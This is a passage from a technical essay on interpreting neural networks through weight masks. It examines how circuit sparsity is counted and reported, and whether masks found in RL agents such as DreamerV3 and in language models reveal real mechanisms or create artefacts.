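Encoding the tasks differently would change the result without changing the agent's behavior. Crabs could be encoded as (1, 1) and shells as (1, −1), instead of (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ replaced by $(v_1+v_2)/2$ and $(v_1-v_2)/2$. The unit would still receive $v_1$ for crabs and $v_2$ for shells. In the example, the new weights are 0.7 and 0, so both masks would keep the first and drop the second, and the context weights would count as entirely shared.

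The task encoding also affects the test on other tasks. When the crab mask runs on the shell task, the crab input is zero and the mask has removed the weights from the shell input, so the network receives no information about the task. The subnetwork may fail for this reason rather than because it lacks the weights for reaching shells. The same effect may help explain why, in the arithmetic experiments by Csordás and colleagues, the feed-forward network tended to add the numbers when given a multiplication problem under the addition mask. Nothing in that mask's training favored keeping the weights from the input that signals multiplication.

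Liu and colleagues report no marked drop in the subnetworks' performance in HoloOcean. If that includes performance on other tasks, the agent did about as well without the context as with it, which would suggest that it hardly used the context.

### What remains informative

The encoding doesn't determine how many of the other weights are task-specific. Those weights generally carry signals in every task, so all masks could keep them. Only about 0.30% of the remaining weights in MiniGrid and 0.21% in HoloOcean are task-specific and start somewhere other than a context input. Given the layer sizes in Laux et al., the HoloOcean percentages fit 227 task-specific weights, 194 from context inputs and 33 from elsewhere. If the agent does distinguish between species, it needs almost no separate weights for this after the first layer. The context could shift the inputs of the hidden units so that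 the same later weights produce different actions. However, because the masks are so lightly pruned, the small number of task-specific weights is weak evidence for this.

The encoding also leaves it unclear how many weights a mask keeps from its own context input. If the 194 weights come from four species inputs with 128 weights each, the masks keep 38% of those 512 weights, compared with 67% of the weights in the whole network. This doesn't suggest that the context weights are unusually important.

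For future work, Liu and colleagues propose randomly removing context weights from the full agent. This would test whether the agent needs these weights, but not whether it uses them to tell tasks apart. The agent with identical crab and shell weights would also perform worse, because its hidden units would lose the constant 0.7. A better control is to replace each context weight in the full agent with its average over all trained tasks. This removes the differences between tasks while still giving every unit a typical constant. The agent with identical weights would not change, while one that relies on the context would lose the information about which species to look for. Another test is to give the full agent the shell context during a crab task and see whether it goes to the shells. Neither test requires a mask, but both require an agent that performs well on the original tasks.

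One could test whether the rest of the network is specialised by leaving all context weights unmasked and training masks on the remaining weights. Csordás and colleagues took a similar precaution with an image classifier. To find the weights that only one class needs, they trained masks on all the other classes. They fixed the output layer to a mask trained on all classes, because otherwise the new mask would have cut the connections to the missing class's output. Accuracy on the missing class still fell by 40 to 60%, which showed that earlier layers also contained weights specific to it. If the context weights were protected in the same way, a crab mask that failed on the shell task would be evidence of specialised weights, because the network would still receive the instruction to look for shells.

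## How sparsity is counted and reported

The 0.16% reported in the DreamerV3 study is a retained fraction, whereas the figure of about 1.5% in the underwater study is the share of weights that belong to only one task's mask. The underwater agent kept between 67% and 87% of its weights.

The percentage kept can be even smaller for circuits in language models. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) found two circuits in CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, that leave out more than 99.96% of its edges. Each edge connects two components, such as an attention head and a feed-forward block, and the method doesn't change the weights inside the components.

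| | Figure | What it counts | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* | 0.16% | parameters in the subnetwork | "the original parameters"; the abstract gives neither their number nor the modules included |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.58% (MiniGrid), 1.45% (HoloOcean) | weights that only one mask keeps | weights that at least one mask keeps, without biases; total not stated |
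| Bhaskar and colleagues | 0.027% and 0.038% | edges in the circuit | all 3,872,820 edges between components |

Liu and colleagues write that the network uses about 1.5% of its weights to tell tasks apart, but their total excludes the weights that no mask keeps. As a share of all the weights, the figures are 1.38% in MiniGrid and 0.97% in HoloOcean.

### The size of the agent

The retained fraction falls as the network grows, even if the circuit stays the same size. A circuit of 20,000 weights is 0.16% of an agent with 12.5 million parameters and 0.01% of one with 200 million, so it looks sixteen times sparser in the larger agent.

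A circuit reported as 0.16% of DreamerV3 could have between 19,200 and 640,000 parameters, because Hafner and colleagues define six sizes of the agent, from 12 million to 400 million parameters. The total parameter count can also change while the memory stays the same size. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses versions with 8.7 and 17.9 million parameters. Both have 512 recurrent units, but the larger one also has convolutional layers for processing images. A memory circuit of 13,900 weights would be 0.16% of the smaller version and 0.08% of the larger.

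The reported sparsity depends just as much on which modules are counted. *CoDreamer* (2024), which describes a version of Dreamer for several communicating agents, lists 16 million parameters for the world model (for inputs other than images), 1.6 million for the actor and 1.7 million for the critic. If a mask covers only the actor and keeps 4,000 of its weights, 0.25% of the actor remains, but so does the whole world model, which leaves about 91% of the two modules' combined parameters.

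In the DreamerV3 study, "original parameters" seems to refer to the whole agent. If the figure instead referred to a single recurrent layer with 512 units and 512 inputs (about 1.6 million weights), the circuit would have only about 2,500 weights. Liu and colleagues describe the study's environment as a MiniGrid memory task, so the study more likely used one of the smaller agents, but this is a guess.

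Training masks on agents of several sizes would show how to interpret the percentage of weights kept. If the number of kept weights stays roughly constant, the task needs a circuit of fixed size, and the percentage mostly reflects the network's spare capacity. If the percentage stays constant instead, the circuit grows with the network.

### Parameters that the mask doesn't cover

Vysogorets and Kempe (2021) note in *Connectivity Matters* that researchers normally don't prune biases or the parameters of normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's signals. Liu and colleagues did not mask the biases, and in their language experiments Csordás and colleagues also did not mask the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words).

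Counting biases makes little difference for the underwater agent, which has about 260 biases and 23,500 weights, but it can determine the result when the reported figure is 0.16%. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights and 512 biases, so biases make up 0.195% of its parameters. Even a mask that deleted every weight would exceed 0.16% if it kept every bias. Layers of this width can reach 0.16% only if the mask also removes biases or the count ignores them.

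Biases outside the mask can also contribute to the agent's performance. In the memory agent, for example, a bias can help keep the recurrent layer's gate closed. If the mask covers only weights, the count omits this part of the mechanism. Leaving an image encoder unmasked would omit much more.

### Weights, components and edges

A circuit usually contains a far smaller percentage of a network's edges than of its weights. For example, a network of 100 components, each with 1,000 weights and each receiving the output of all earlier ones, has 4,950 edges. A circuit that runs through 40 of the components in a chain uses 39 edges, or 0.8%, but contains 40% of both the components and the weights.

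The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so circuits in larger models look sparser by this measure too. The circuit that Conmy and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has 68 of about 32,000 edges, or 0.21%. The smaller of the two CodeLlama circuits has 1,041 edges, or 0.027%, which makes it eight times sparser even though it has fifteen times as many edges. A smaller percentage therefore need not mean a smaller circuit. The tasks and search methods differ, so this comparison doesn't show that the larger model needs more edges for the same job.

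Removing an edge also differs from deleting a weight. Bhaskar and colleagues replace the signal on each removed edge with the one the full model produces for a similar prompt with a different answer. The 1,041-edge circuit therefore needs the full model to run, whereas a masked agent can run without the original.

Gao and colleagues use the word "edge" for a single non-zero weight. In a language model they trained to have few non-zero weights, the circuit for closing a string in Python code has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Those nine edges are nine individual weights, whereas nine edges in CodeLlama could connect components with millions of weights. Gao and colleagues report the geometric mean number of edges across tasks, an absolute count that doesn't shrink just because the model is larger.

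Some units can be converted into others. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits in language models, measures all circuit sizes in edges. As *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains, a component counts as all of its outgoing edges, and one of its $d$ neurons counts as $1/d$ of that. If a component has 768 neurons and 20 outgoing edges, keeping 96 neurons counts as 2.5 edges. For weight masks in an agent, it would be simpler to also report how many hidden units still have both an incoming and an outgoing weight, because the same 20,000 weights are much easier to study if they connect 300 units than if they connect 5,000.

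### Which mask and which run

The final mask can be much smaller than the expected size of the random masks used in training. Suppose it keeps 20,000 of 12.5 million weights, and each of the others finishes training with a keep probability of 0.002. Those other weights add about 25,000 to the expected size, more than doubling it. With a keep probability of 0.0002, they would add only about 2,500. In most of the networks that Csordás and colleagues studied, the weights that finished below 0.0002 far outnumbered those the mask kept, so the difference was probably modest. In any case, the reported size and return should come from the same mask.

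The target sparsity used in training is even less reliable. Bhaskar and colleagues use L0 gates and raise the target during training. They advise setting it above 1, which no circuit can reach, because runs usually end slightly below the target. For their published figures, they count the edges after rounding the gates.

Reporting only the lowest fraction from several runs also tends to make subnetworks look sparser than they typically are. Suppose ten masks keep 0.30% of the weights on average, with a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points. If the fractions are normally distributed, the smallest of the ten will be about 0.16% on average. The DreamerV3 study's 0.16% may be such a minimum. Csordás and colleagues generally report means and standard deviations over ten runs.

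When circuits from several runs are combined, the reported sparsity also depends on how often an edge must appear to be counted. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports repeated searches for a circuit in GPT-2 small under different settings. Of 32,491 possible edges, 464 (1.4%) appeared in at least one circuit, 94 (0.3%) in at least 30% of the circuits, and 7 (0.02%) in more than 80%.

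### The performance behind the figure

Circuits with the same sparsity can differ greatly in quality. Bhaskar and colleagues compared three search methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. All three circuits left out about 96.6% of the edges. With 200 examples for the search, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for their method, 0.92 for the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, and 3.47 for a faster approximation. Only the first of these is better than the 0.69 that results from choosing randomly between the two names.

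The size of the circuit found also depends on how good the search is. On the same kind of sentence, Bhaskar and colleagues matched the older algorithm's faithfulness with 2.65 times fewer edges. A better search might find a smaller circuit, so a published retained fraction is at best an upper limit on what the task needs.

Circuits described as "matching the full model" can still disagree a fair amount. Bhaskar and colleagues trained two CodeLlama circuits to evaluate logical expressions made of "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not", one on prompts with instructions and the other on prompts with worked examples.

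| Prompt | Edges | Circuit accuracy | Full model accuracy | Same answer as full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,041 | 79.25% | 82.00% | 90.00% |
| Worked examples | 1,464 | 87.25% | 89.25% | 91.25% |

With instructions, the accuracies differ by 2.75 points, but the circuit and the model give different answers on 10% of the expressions. The circuit is right on some of these where the model is wrong, which narrows the accuracy gap. Guessing would get about 50% of the answers right, and the circuit recovers 91% of the model's advantage over that baseline.

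The two circuits share 653 edges, whereas two random circuits of these sizes would share less than one on average. These 653 edges alone reach 72.5% accuracy with instructions. A researcher who accepts 72% accuracy could therefore report a circuit more than a third smaller.

Harder test cases can require a much larger circuit. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes a method that edits facts in language models by changing only the weights in a circuit. In GPT-2 Large, circuits with 100 to 300 edges gave about 62% accuracy on single-fact questions but about 25% on questions that chain four facts. Performance levelled off only beyond 2,000 edges. Similarly, a memory agent's circuit might look smaller if every test hallway is short. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) also warns that the circuit a search returns can depend heavily on the performance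 measure and the tolerance.

A curve of performance against size avoids having to pick one tolerance. Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to 100%. For an agent, with $C_k$ for the subnetwork that keeps a fraction $k$ of the weights, their measure of faithfulness becomes

$$f(k) = \frac{J(C_k) - J_0}{J(\text{full agent}) - J_0}.$$

In the benchmark, $J_0$ is the performance with every component removed. For the memory agent, a better choice of $J_0$ is 0.41, the return from guessing. With that choice, a subnetwork that earns 0.80 scores 0.95, and one that has lost its memory but still reaches the fork scores 0 instead of 0.5.

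Mueller and colleagues summarise the curve in two ways. The area under it is larger when small circuits perform well. The area between the curve and the line $f = 1$ measures how far the circuits' performance is from the full model's, so it also increases when circuits outperform the model. The second measure is suitable when the researcher also wants to explain the agent's mistakes.

Neither area is very useful for comparing masks as sparse as the one in the DreamerV3 study. On a linear scale, sizes below 1% take up a hundredth of the horizontal axis. A method that reaches full performance at 0.16% and one that needs 1% would therefore differ by less than 0.01 in either area, unless at small sizes the second does much worse than guessing. A logarithmic scale for the retained fraction would make the difference visible.

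### Kept weights that do nothing

A mask can keep weights that have no effect because other deletions have cut them off. Take a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output, which has nine weights. Suppose that the mask keeps four of them:

```
x1 ---> a ---> y     complete path
x2 ---> b            b has no outgoing weight
        c ---> y     c has no incoming weight
```

The network keeps four of its nine weights, or 44%, but only two of those four lie on a path from an input to the output. Vysogorets and Kempe call the usual measure, the fraction of weights removed, "direct sparsity". Here it is 5/9. Effective sparsity also counts the two disconnected weights as removed, which gives 7/9.

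Unmasked biases complicate this. Unit $b$ can't affect the output, whatever its bias. Unit $c$ receives no input, but if its bias is positive, it can still send a constant to $y$. One can add this constant to the bias of $y$ and then delete the weight from $c$ to $y$ without changing the network's output.

Direct and effective sparsity can differ greatly. Vysogorets and Kempe randomly deleted 99% of the weights in LeNet-300-100, a digit classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and ten outputs. This left about 2,660 weights, but only about a tenth of them still had any effect. Most of the disconnection starts near the output. Each unit in the second hidden layer has ten outgoing weights, and the probability that all ten are deleted is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. Weights that lead only to such units then have no effect either.

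Learned masks should have a smaller gap, because the sparsity penalty removes weights with no effect on the output. Vysogorets and Kempe found almost no gap for two methods that prune over many rounds and give disconnected weights the lowest score. But some disconnected weights can remain if training stops early or if the final threshold cuts a path that was usually intact in the random masks.

Checking this takes one pass through the network. Vysogorets and Kempe replace the kept weights with their absolute values, drop the non-linear functions, set every input to one and add up the outputs. Multiplying each weight by its gradient then gives the total strength of all paths through that weight, which is zero only if no such path exists. In a recurrent agent, the paths have to run across time steps, since a memory weight may connect an observation at step 2 to an action at step 20. The output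 should be the action, because otherwise weights that only help DreamerV3 reconstruct its observations would count as active.

Effective sparsity also suggests a fairer random baseline, since a random mask of the same size as a learned one may have far fewer working weights. Matching the number of weights in each layer helps, and one can add weights until the effective sizes match. Vysogorets and Kempe found that when 1% to 10% of the weights were kept, random masks with the same number of weights per layer as those from three more elaborate pruning methods did about as well or better. But they trained the networks after pruning, and random masks over frozen weights would probably do much worse. Their results were also more mixed at higher sparsities, and keeping only 0.16% of the weights is well into that range.

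### How much a mask could memorise

Choosing which weights to keep is itself a way of storing information. If each of $N$ weights stays with probability $p$, specifying the mask takes about $N H(p)$ bits, where

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.0016$, this is $0.0149 + 0.0023 \approx 0.017$ bits per weight. For 12 million weights, the total is about 206,000 bits, or almost 11 bits for each of the 19,200 weights that remain.

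Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, argue that a mask learned from data is effectively a set of binary parameters. They count effective parameters as the number of kept weights plus the mutual information between the mask and the data, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Mutual information is the number of bits the mask reveals about the data, and it can't exceed the $N H(p)$ bits that specify the mask. Their theorem covers networks that fit noisy data very closely, so it doesn't directly apply to an agent, but it explains why a subnetwork with few weights can still overfit.

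Suppose we train a mask for the memory agent on 1,000 fixed layouts. Recording the correct turn for each takes only 1,000 bits, and the mask can hold up to 206,000, although a trained mask may not store any such record. If small details near the fork identify the layout, the mask could select weights that map those details to the correct turn. The subnetwork would then earn the full return on the training layouts without retaining the cue, but perform at chance on new ones. Testing on new layouts would reveal this memorization, and generating new layouts throughout training would make it much less likely.

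Bhaskar and colleagues point out that earlier work tested circuits on the same examples used to find them, and they kept separate test sets. Specifying 1,041 out of 3.87 million edges takes about 13,800 bits, while the true-or-false answers to their 3,840 training expressions contain at most 3,840 bits. The mask could in principle have stored all the answers, so the separate test set of 3,070 expressions was necessary.

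The percentage of weights kept is, on its own, a poor guide to the risk that a mask overfits. Specifying which 20,000 weights to keep takes about 215,000 bits in an agent with 12.5 million weights and about 295,000 bits in one with 200 million. The larger agent's mask is sixteen times sparser by percentage but has more room to overfit. A rule that keeps the largest weights needs only the trained weights and a cutoff. It can't adapt to the episodes used for mask training, so it is a useful baseline for a learned mask.

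### What to report

*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) found that pruning papers often reported too few sizes, no averages and unclear measures. It recommended at least five sizes per curve and the same measures for the original model. For a circuit in an RL agent, a report should give:

- the number of parameters in the whole agent, in the modules that run when it acts, and under the mask, with unmasked biases and other parameters listed separately;
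- the number of kept weights in each layer after thresholding, and how many of them lie on a path to the action;
- the mean and spread over several masks and several separately trained agents, including runs that failed;
- the returns of the full agent, the subnetwork and guessing, on episodes that played no part in training the mask or choosing the penalty;
- the whole curve of return against retained fraction, on a logarithmic scale, with the tolerance that determined the headline figure;
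- the same curve for random masks and for masks that keep the largest weights, both matched to the learned mask in every layer.

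## Whether a mask finds a computation or creates one

Even when its size is counted correctly, a small subnetwork can perform as well as the full agent without showing how the full agent works. Deleting weights changes what a network computes, so a search for the weights that produce a behaviour can create the behaviour instead of finding it.

### Paths that cancel

Suppose a network computes the same value $h$ in two hidden units and subtracts the second from the first. The output is $h - h = 0$ for every input. If a mask deletes the second path, the output becomes $h$. Every remaining weight has its trained value, but the intact network never produced this output.

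With a third path, the mask can be wrong even if the intact network does perform the task. Let the inputs be non-negative, and let the network compute

$$y = x_1 + x_2 - x_2,$$

with a separate hidden unit for each term. That takes six weights, two per path. The intact network always outputs $x_1$, and changing $x_2$ has no effect. Now suppose that $x_1 = x_2$ in all the states used to train the mask. A mask that keeps only the path for $+x_2$ matches the intact network perfectly with two weights.

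In the memory agent, $x_1$ might be the remembered cue and $x_2$ a detail near the fork that correlates with the cue in the training layouts. The mask would then select a circuit that uses this detail, even though the intact agent relies on its memory.

| Network | Output | $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ | $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | $x_1 + x_2 - x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Only the $+x_2$ path | $x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
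| Everything except the $+x_2$ path | $x_1 - x_2$ | 0 | 1 |

This wrong circuit passes both standard tests on the training states. It is sufficient, because it gives the right output alone, and it looks necessary, because the network fails without it. The path for $x_1$ is just as small and accurate, so the loss does not favour it over the wrong circuit. The mistake shows up only in states where the two inputs differ.

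Partial cancellation is not unusual in trained networks, though exact cancellation is probably rare. If a unit sums 512 signals of size 1 with random signs, most of them cancel and the total is typically about 20. Deleting the negative signals raises the total to about 256. A mask can therefore produce a strong signal from inputs that had almost no net effect in the intact network.

The argument that masks may create circuits has four premises:

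1. Deleting weights can produce a function that the intact network doesn't compute.
2. A large network has so many possible masks that some of them perform the task even if the network never learned it.
3. Gradient descent can find such masks.
4. The loss depends only on the outputs and the size of the mask, so it doesn't favour masks that preserve the original computation.

If all four hold, good performance by a masked network is not enough to show that the intact network works the same way. Whether published circuits are artefacts still depends on how easily gradient descent finds a mask that creates a new solution when the trained network's original one is also available.

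### Masks on untrained networks

Results from image classifiers with random weights strongly support the second and third premises. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) froze networks at their random starting weights and trained only the masks. Their method closely resembles circuit extraction with random masks but has no sparsity penalty. The trained masks removed 7% to 89% of the weights.

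| Accuracy | No mask | Mask from a training run | Learned mask | Learned mask, rescaled | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), fully connected network | about 10% | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10), six convolutional layers | about 10% | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

Every column except the last uses random weights. To make the masks in the second column, Zhou and colleagues trained the network, noted which weights ended up large without changing sign, and kept those weights at their starting values. The rescaled version multiplies the remaining weights in each layer by a constant to make up for the deleted ones.

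Zhou and colleagues conclude that masking is a form of training. Setting a weight to zero moves it, and a good mask moves weights in the direction that ordinary training would have moved them. They tested this in lottery-ticket experiments, which retrain the surviving weights after pruning. Results improved when they set a pruned weight to zero only if training had moved it towards zero, and otherwise left it at its starting value. When they reversed this rule, the networks did worse than with all pruned weights left at their starting values.

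The effect also appears on much harder data. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave each weight a trainable score and kept a fixed percentage of the weights in every layer, choosing those with the highest scores. Keeping 30% of the weights in a random Wide ResNet-50 (20.6 million) gave 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photos. A trained ResNet-34, a smaller network, reaches the same accuracy with 21.8 million parameters. Training all the weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gives 78.1%.

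They also argue informally that such subnetworks exist. Suppose a given subnetwork of a random network has a tiny probability $q$ of being close enough to a good trained network. The chance that none of $S$ subnetworks is close enough is roughly $(1-q)^S$, which approaches zero as the network widens, because $S$ grows so fast. The argument treats overlapping subnetworks as independent. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gives a rigorous proof that a large enough random network very probably contains a subnetwork that approximates any given smaller network with bounded weights.

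A mask can create a computation by selecting from random weights. Suppose the target is to multiply an input $x$ by 0.5, using a random layer of 300 hidden units. Each unit computes $\max(0, ux)$ and multiplies the result by a second weight $v$, with $u$ and $v$ drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A unit with positive $u$ contributes $uvx$ when $x$ is positive, and a unit with negative $u$ contributes $uvx$ when $x$ is negative. The mask must keep one unit of each kind with $uv$ close to 0.5. About one unit in 58 has a positive $u$ and a product between 0.45 and 0.55, and the same is true for negative $u$. Among 300 units, the chance of finding both is about 99%. A mask that keeps only these two units multiplies $x$ by 0.5 to within 10%, without any training of the weights.

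### Masks on untrained agents

Training only a mask over random weights also works in reinforcement learning. In *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022), Ben-Iwhiwhu, Nath and colleagues trained agents on several tasks in sequence, using one fixed random network. For each task, a standard RL algorithm (PPO or IMPALA) adjusted only the mask scores to increase the reward, and the agent kept the weights with scores above zero. Since the weights are random and frozen, everything the agent has learned about a task is in that task's mask. *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks* (2023) builds on this by treating masks, again over a fixed random network, as knowledge to share.

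On ten MiniGrid tasks, in which the agent must cross rooms with walls or lava, the masked random network scored about 1,380. Ordinary PPO scored 299, and a stronger baseline, which trains the weights but penalises changes to those that earlier tasks need, scored 959. The scores add up performance on all the tasks throughout training, so they heavily penalise forgetting. They show that deletions alone can turn a random network into a working agent, but not that masks match trained weights on a single task.

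Binary masks failed on simulated robot arms, where actions are continuous. They scored 20, against 247 for masks whose nonzero entries could take any positive value. Each type had only three runs, so the uncertainty is large, but the intervals don't overlap. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues suggest that making the mask binary may hurt training when both inputs and outputs are continuous. If so, circuits created by the mask are a greater worry for agents with a few discrete actions, such as the memory agent.

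### What changes at 0.16%

None of these results involves masks as sparse as the one reported for DreamerV3, which keeps 0.16% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues tried keeping between 10% and 90%, so even their sparsest masks kept about 60 times that fraction. Accuracy was best between 30% and 70% and worst towards the two ends. They attribute this to the number of possible masks, which is largest when half of the weights are kept. A random network of ordinary size would probably do badly with only 0.16% of its weights, so a very sparse mask plausibly relies more on what training put into the network.

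The percentage is only a rough guide. In the example with 300 hidden units, the mask keeps 4 of 600 weights, or 0.67%. With 1,250 units, it would keep 0.16% and could, with the same probability, get within about 0.012 of the target instead of 0.05. The sparser mask is more accurate because it has more candidates for each weight it keeps. Similarly, Ramanujan and colleagues found in practice that accuracy rose when they widened the network and held the number of kept weights fixed.

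The number of weights the task needs and the number available in the network matter more. Remembering one of two objects is far simpler than recognising ImageNet photos, and DreamerV3 has millions of weights. Nobody seems to have tested whether a DreamerV3 agent with random weights could do the task using the same number of weights as the published circuit.

A strong sparsity penalty can favour a circuit the mask creates over the one the agent already uses. Suppose the intact agent's mechanism uses 40,000 weights, and another combination performs equally well with 14,000. The penalty then pushes the mask towards the smaller one. The mask might keep the original mechanism under mild pruning and lose it only at extreme sparsity, where the result looks most impressive.

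### Masking half of the layers

Csordás and colleagues tested whether the results on random networks undermined their method. They trained masks as usual, then applied them to only about half of the network, either the layers near the input or the layers near the output. If the masked layers had switched to a different computation, their signals should no longer be compatible with the unmasked layers, which had learned to work with the original signals.

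Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case, across feed-forward, recurrent and convolutional networks and a transformer. The exception was a feed-forward network with four layers of 2,000 units that performed the double addition. When Csordás and colleagues masked its early layers, accuracy dropped sharply, although it stayed well above chance. A version with 800 units per layer behaved like the other networks. The researchers suspect that the larger network combined several routes to the answer, and that masking only the early layers cut some of these routes in half.

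This is fairly good evidence that masks don't usually replace the whole computation. Hundreds of signals cross from one half of such a network to the other, and a completely new encoding would be unlikely to fit by chance.

But the test can miss a circuit that the mask created. In the network that computes $x_1 + x_2 - x_2$, masking only the first layer turns off the other two hidden units, and masking only the second layer disconnects them from the output. The masked network outputs $x_2$ in both cases, so the wrong circuit passes the test.

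The result is also hard to extend to DreamerV3. An agent with millions of parameters and one object to remember is more like the oversized network than the smaller ones. Even a failure at 0.16% would be ambiguous, since a unit in the unmasked half that normally adds up hundreds of signals might receive only a handful, and it could fail just because the usual background signals are missing.

The copied-weight experiment described earlier, in which the masks correctly shared almost all of the hidden weights, is weaker evidence on this point. The hidden layers received the same signals for both pairs of numbers, so training the two hidden masks meant solving the same problem twice. A consistent procedure would select the same weights both times, whether those weights were the original mechanism or an artefact.

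Csordás and colleagues also argue that masks on trained networks can generally be trusted because training tunes a network's subnetworks to its task, which should leave fewer that do something radically different. That is plausible, but the masks in *Piggyback* enabled pretrained image networks to perform tasks they had not been trained on.

Their better argument is that the full network already performs the task well, so the easiest way to get good performance is to select the weights that already do it. They also start training with 90% of the weights in place, so the original computation may still be largely working, and replacing it would do little to reduce the loss. Liu and colleagues start with about half of the weights missing, so this second point applies less to their masks.

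Csordás and colleagues also point out that masks on random networks did worse on harder tasks. This is less reassuring given the ImageNet result, and it does not help with a task as simple as remembering a ball or a key.

### Lottery tickets in RL agents

Lottery-ticket experiments show how much a mask alone can tell an RL agent about its task. Vischer and colleagues trained an agent, removed the 20% of weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their starting values, and trained again. They repeated this over many rounds. (Getting down to 0.16% at this rate would take 29 rounds.) To find out whether the mask or the starting weights mattered, they compared four versions of the pruned network, all of which then trained again:

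| Version | Mask | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket | original | original |
| Permuted weights | original | shuffled within each layer |
| Permuted mask and weights | shuffled within each layer | shuffled within each layer |
| Random | random across the whole network | new random values |

In fully connected agents, shuffling the weights made little difference. Shuffling the mask as well made performance drop at much lower sparsity, so most of the benefit came from the choice of connections rather than their starting values. In agents with convolutional layers, the starting weights mattered more.

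The masks also removed inputs in sensible ways. In one grid game, the agent collects coins while avoiding poison and two enemies that patrol gaps in a wall. It receives a separate map for each kind of object. On the enemy map, the mask pruned only squares the enemies can't reach. A dense network that received only the remaining inputs learned the game as quickly as one that received all of them. In a simplified version of Space Invaders, the mask dropped information about enemy bullets more than one step away.

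The unreachable squares are poor evidence that a mask has found the real mechanism. Their inputs are always zero, so their weights never receive a gradient and can't affect the output. A learned mask with a sparsity penalty would drop these weights whether it had found the rest of the circuit or created it. The distant bullets are more informative because they appear in the input, but they only show that a retrained agent can do without them. The original agent may still have used them.

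Part of the pattern also comes from the pruning rule. A common way of choosing starting weights gives smaller values to layers with many inputs, so a rule that removes the smallest weights prunes those layers more heavily. Vischer and colleagues found that pruning identified the important inputs more reliably when they made the input layer's starting weights ten times smaller.

*RLx2* (Tan, Hu et al., 2022) found that a fixed mask can be much less useful. Its agents are sparse throughout training. Every 10,000 steps, the algorithm removes some of the smallest weights and adds connections where the gradient is large. Tan and colleagues then trained an agent using the final mask from one run, keeping it fixed throughout. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with 4% of the actor's weights kept, the fixed mask did clearly worse than the changing one under RL. When the agent learned by imitating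 an expert, the fixed mask did almost as well as a dense network.

Tan and colleagues attribute this to the moving targets in RL, where an agent learns partly from its own changing estimates. Their result shows that a good final mask can leave out connections that an agent needs to learn the task. It doesn't directly contradict the result of Vischer and colleagues, who used different RL algorithms for most of their experiments and got their masks by pruning dense networks.

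All these agents were free to learn new weights after pruning, so neither study shows whether a mask over frozen weights preserves the original mechanism. They add to the artefact argument by showing that a mask can hold a large share of the information an agent needs. Shuffling the surviving weights of a frozen subnetwork and checking whether it still works, as in the permuted-weight test, wouldn't help much in detecting artefacts. Ramanujan and colleagues note that their masks depend on the particular random weights underneath, so shuffling would probably break both created and real circuits.

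### Masks that improve undertrained agents

*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* claims that masks can improve undertrained agents. The results on random networks bear most directly on this claim, because a random network has had no training and masks still improve it greatly. The closest comparison is in the second column of the table for image classifiers, where a mask taken from a trained network raised the accuracy of its untrained copy on digits from about 10% to 79%. The untrained copy had not learned to recognise digits, so the improvement came from information that the mask carried back from later training. A mask from a fully trained DreamerV3 agent could improve an earlier copy in the same way.

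Csordás and colleagues' reasons for trusting masks mostly don't apply to a mask that improves an undertrained agent. They chose tasks that the network had already learned, so that the mask only had to select the right weights. Such an agent hasn't fully learned its task, and the mask has to change its behaviour to improve it.

One can still reasonably argue that the circuit is real, because the mask might only remove interference from a memory that the world model already holds. If the mask is also very sparse, it may not be able to build that memory from random weights.

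Comparing returns during training, as suggested earlier, can separate the two explanations if the comparison includes step zero and keeps the number of weights fixed. If the masked agent already earns 0.80 at step zero, its later success is not evidence that a circuit has emerged. If it earns 0.41 or less for the first tenth of training and then rises to 0.80 while the full agent still performs at chance, training must have added something the mask depends on. The case for a memory circuit would be stronger if a linear probe began to decode the cue from the recurrent state at about the same time.

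### Controls for created circuits

The most direct control for a fully trained agent is to repeat the whole procedure on an agent with random weights. The masks should cover the same layers in both agents, and any layers outside the mask should keep their trained weights in both. The penalty should be tuned separately for each agent. The random agent's own outputs are useless as a target, so both masks should be trained either to match the trained agent's outputs or to maximise return.

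The choice of random weights also affects how well a masked network performs. Ramanujan and colleagues kept 30% of a random ResNet-50 and got 61.7% accuracy on ImageNet when the weights came from a normal distribution, but 68.6% when all weights in a layer had the same size and only their signs were random. A control made by shuffling the trained agent's weights within each layer avoids this choice, because it has exactly the same weight sizes as the agent.

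If masking the random agent gives the same return with the same number of weights, the circuit is no evidence about the trained agent's mechanism. If the random agent needs a hundred times as many weights, training clearly matters, but the mask might still be creating a new circuit from the trained agent's useful features for recognising objects and walls.

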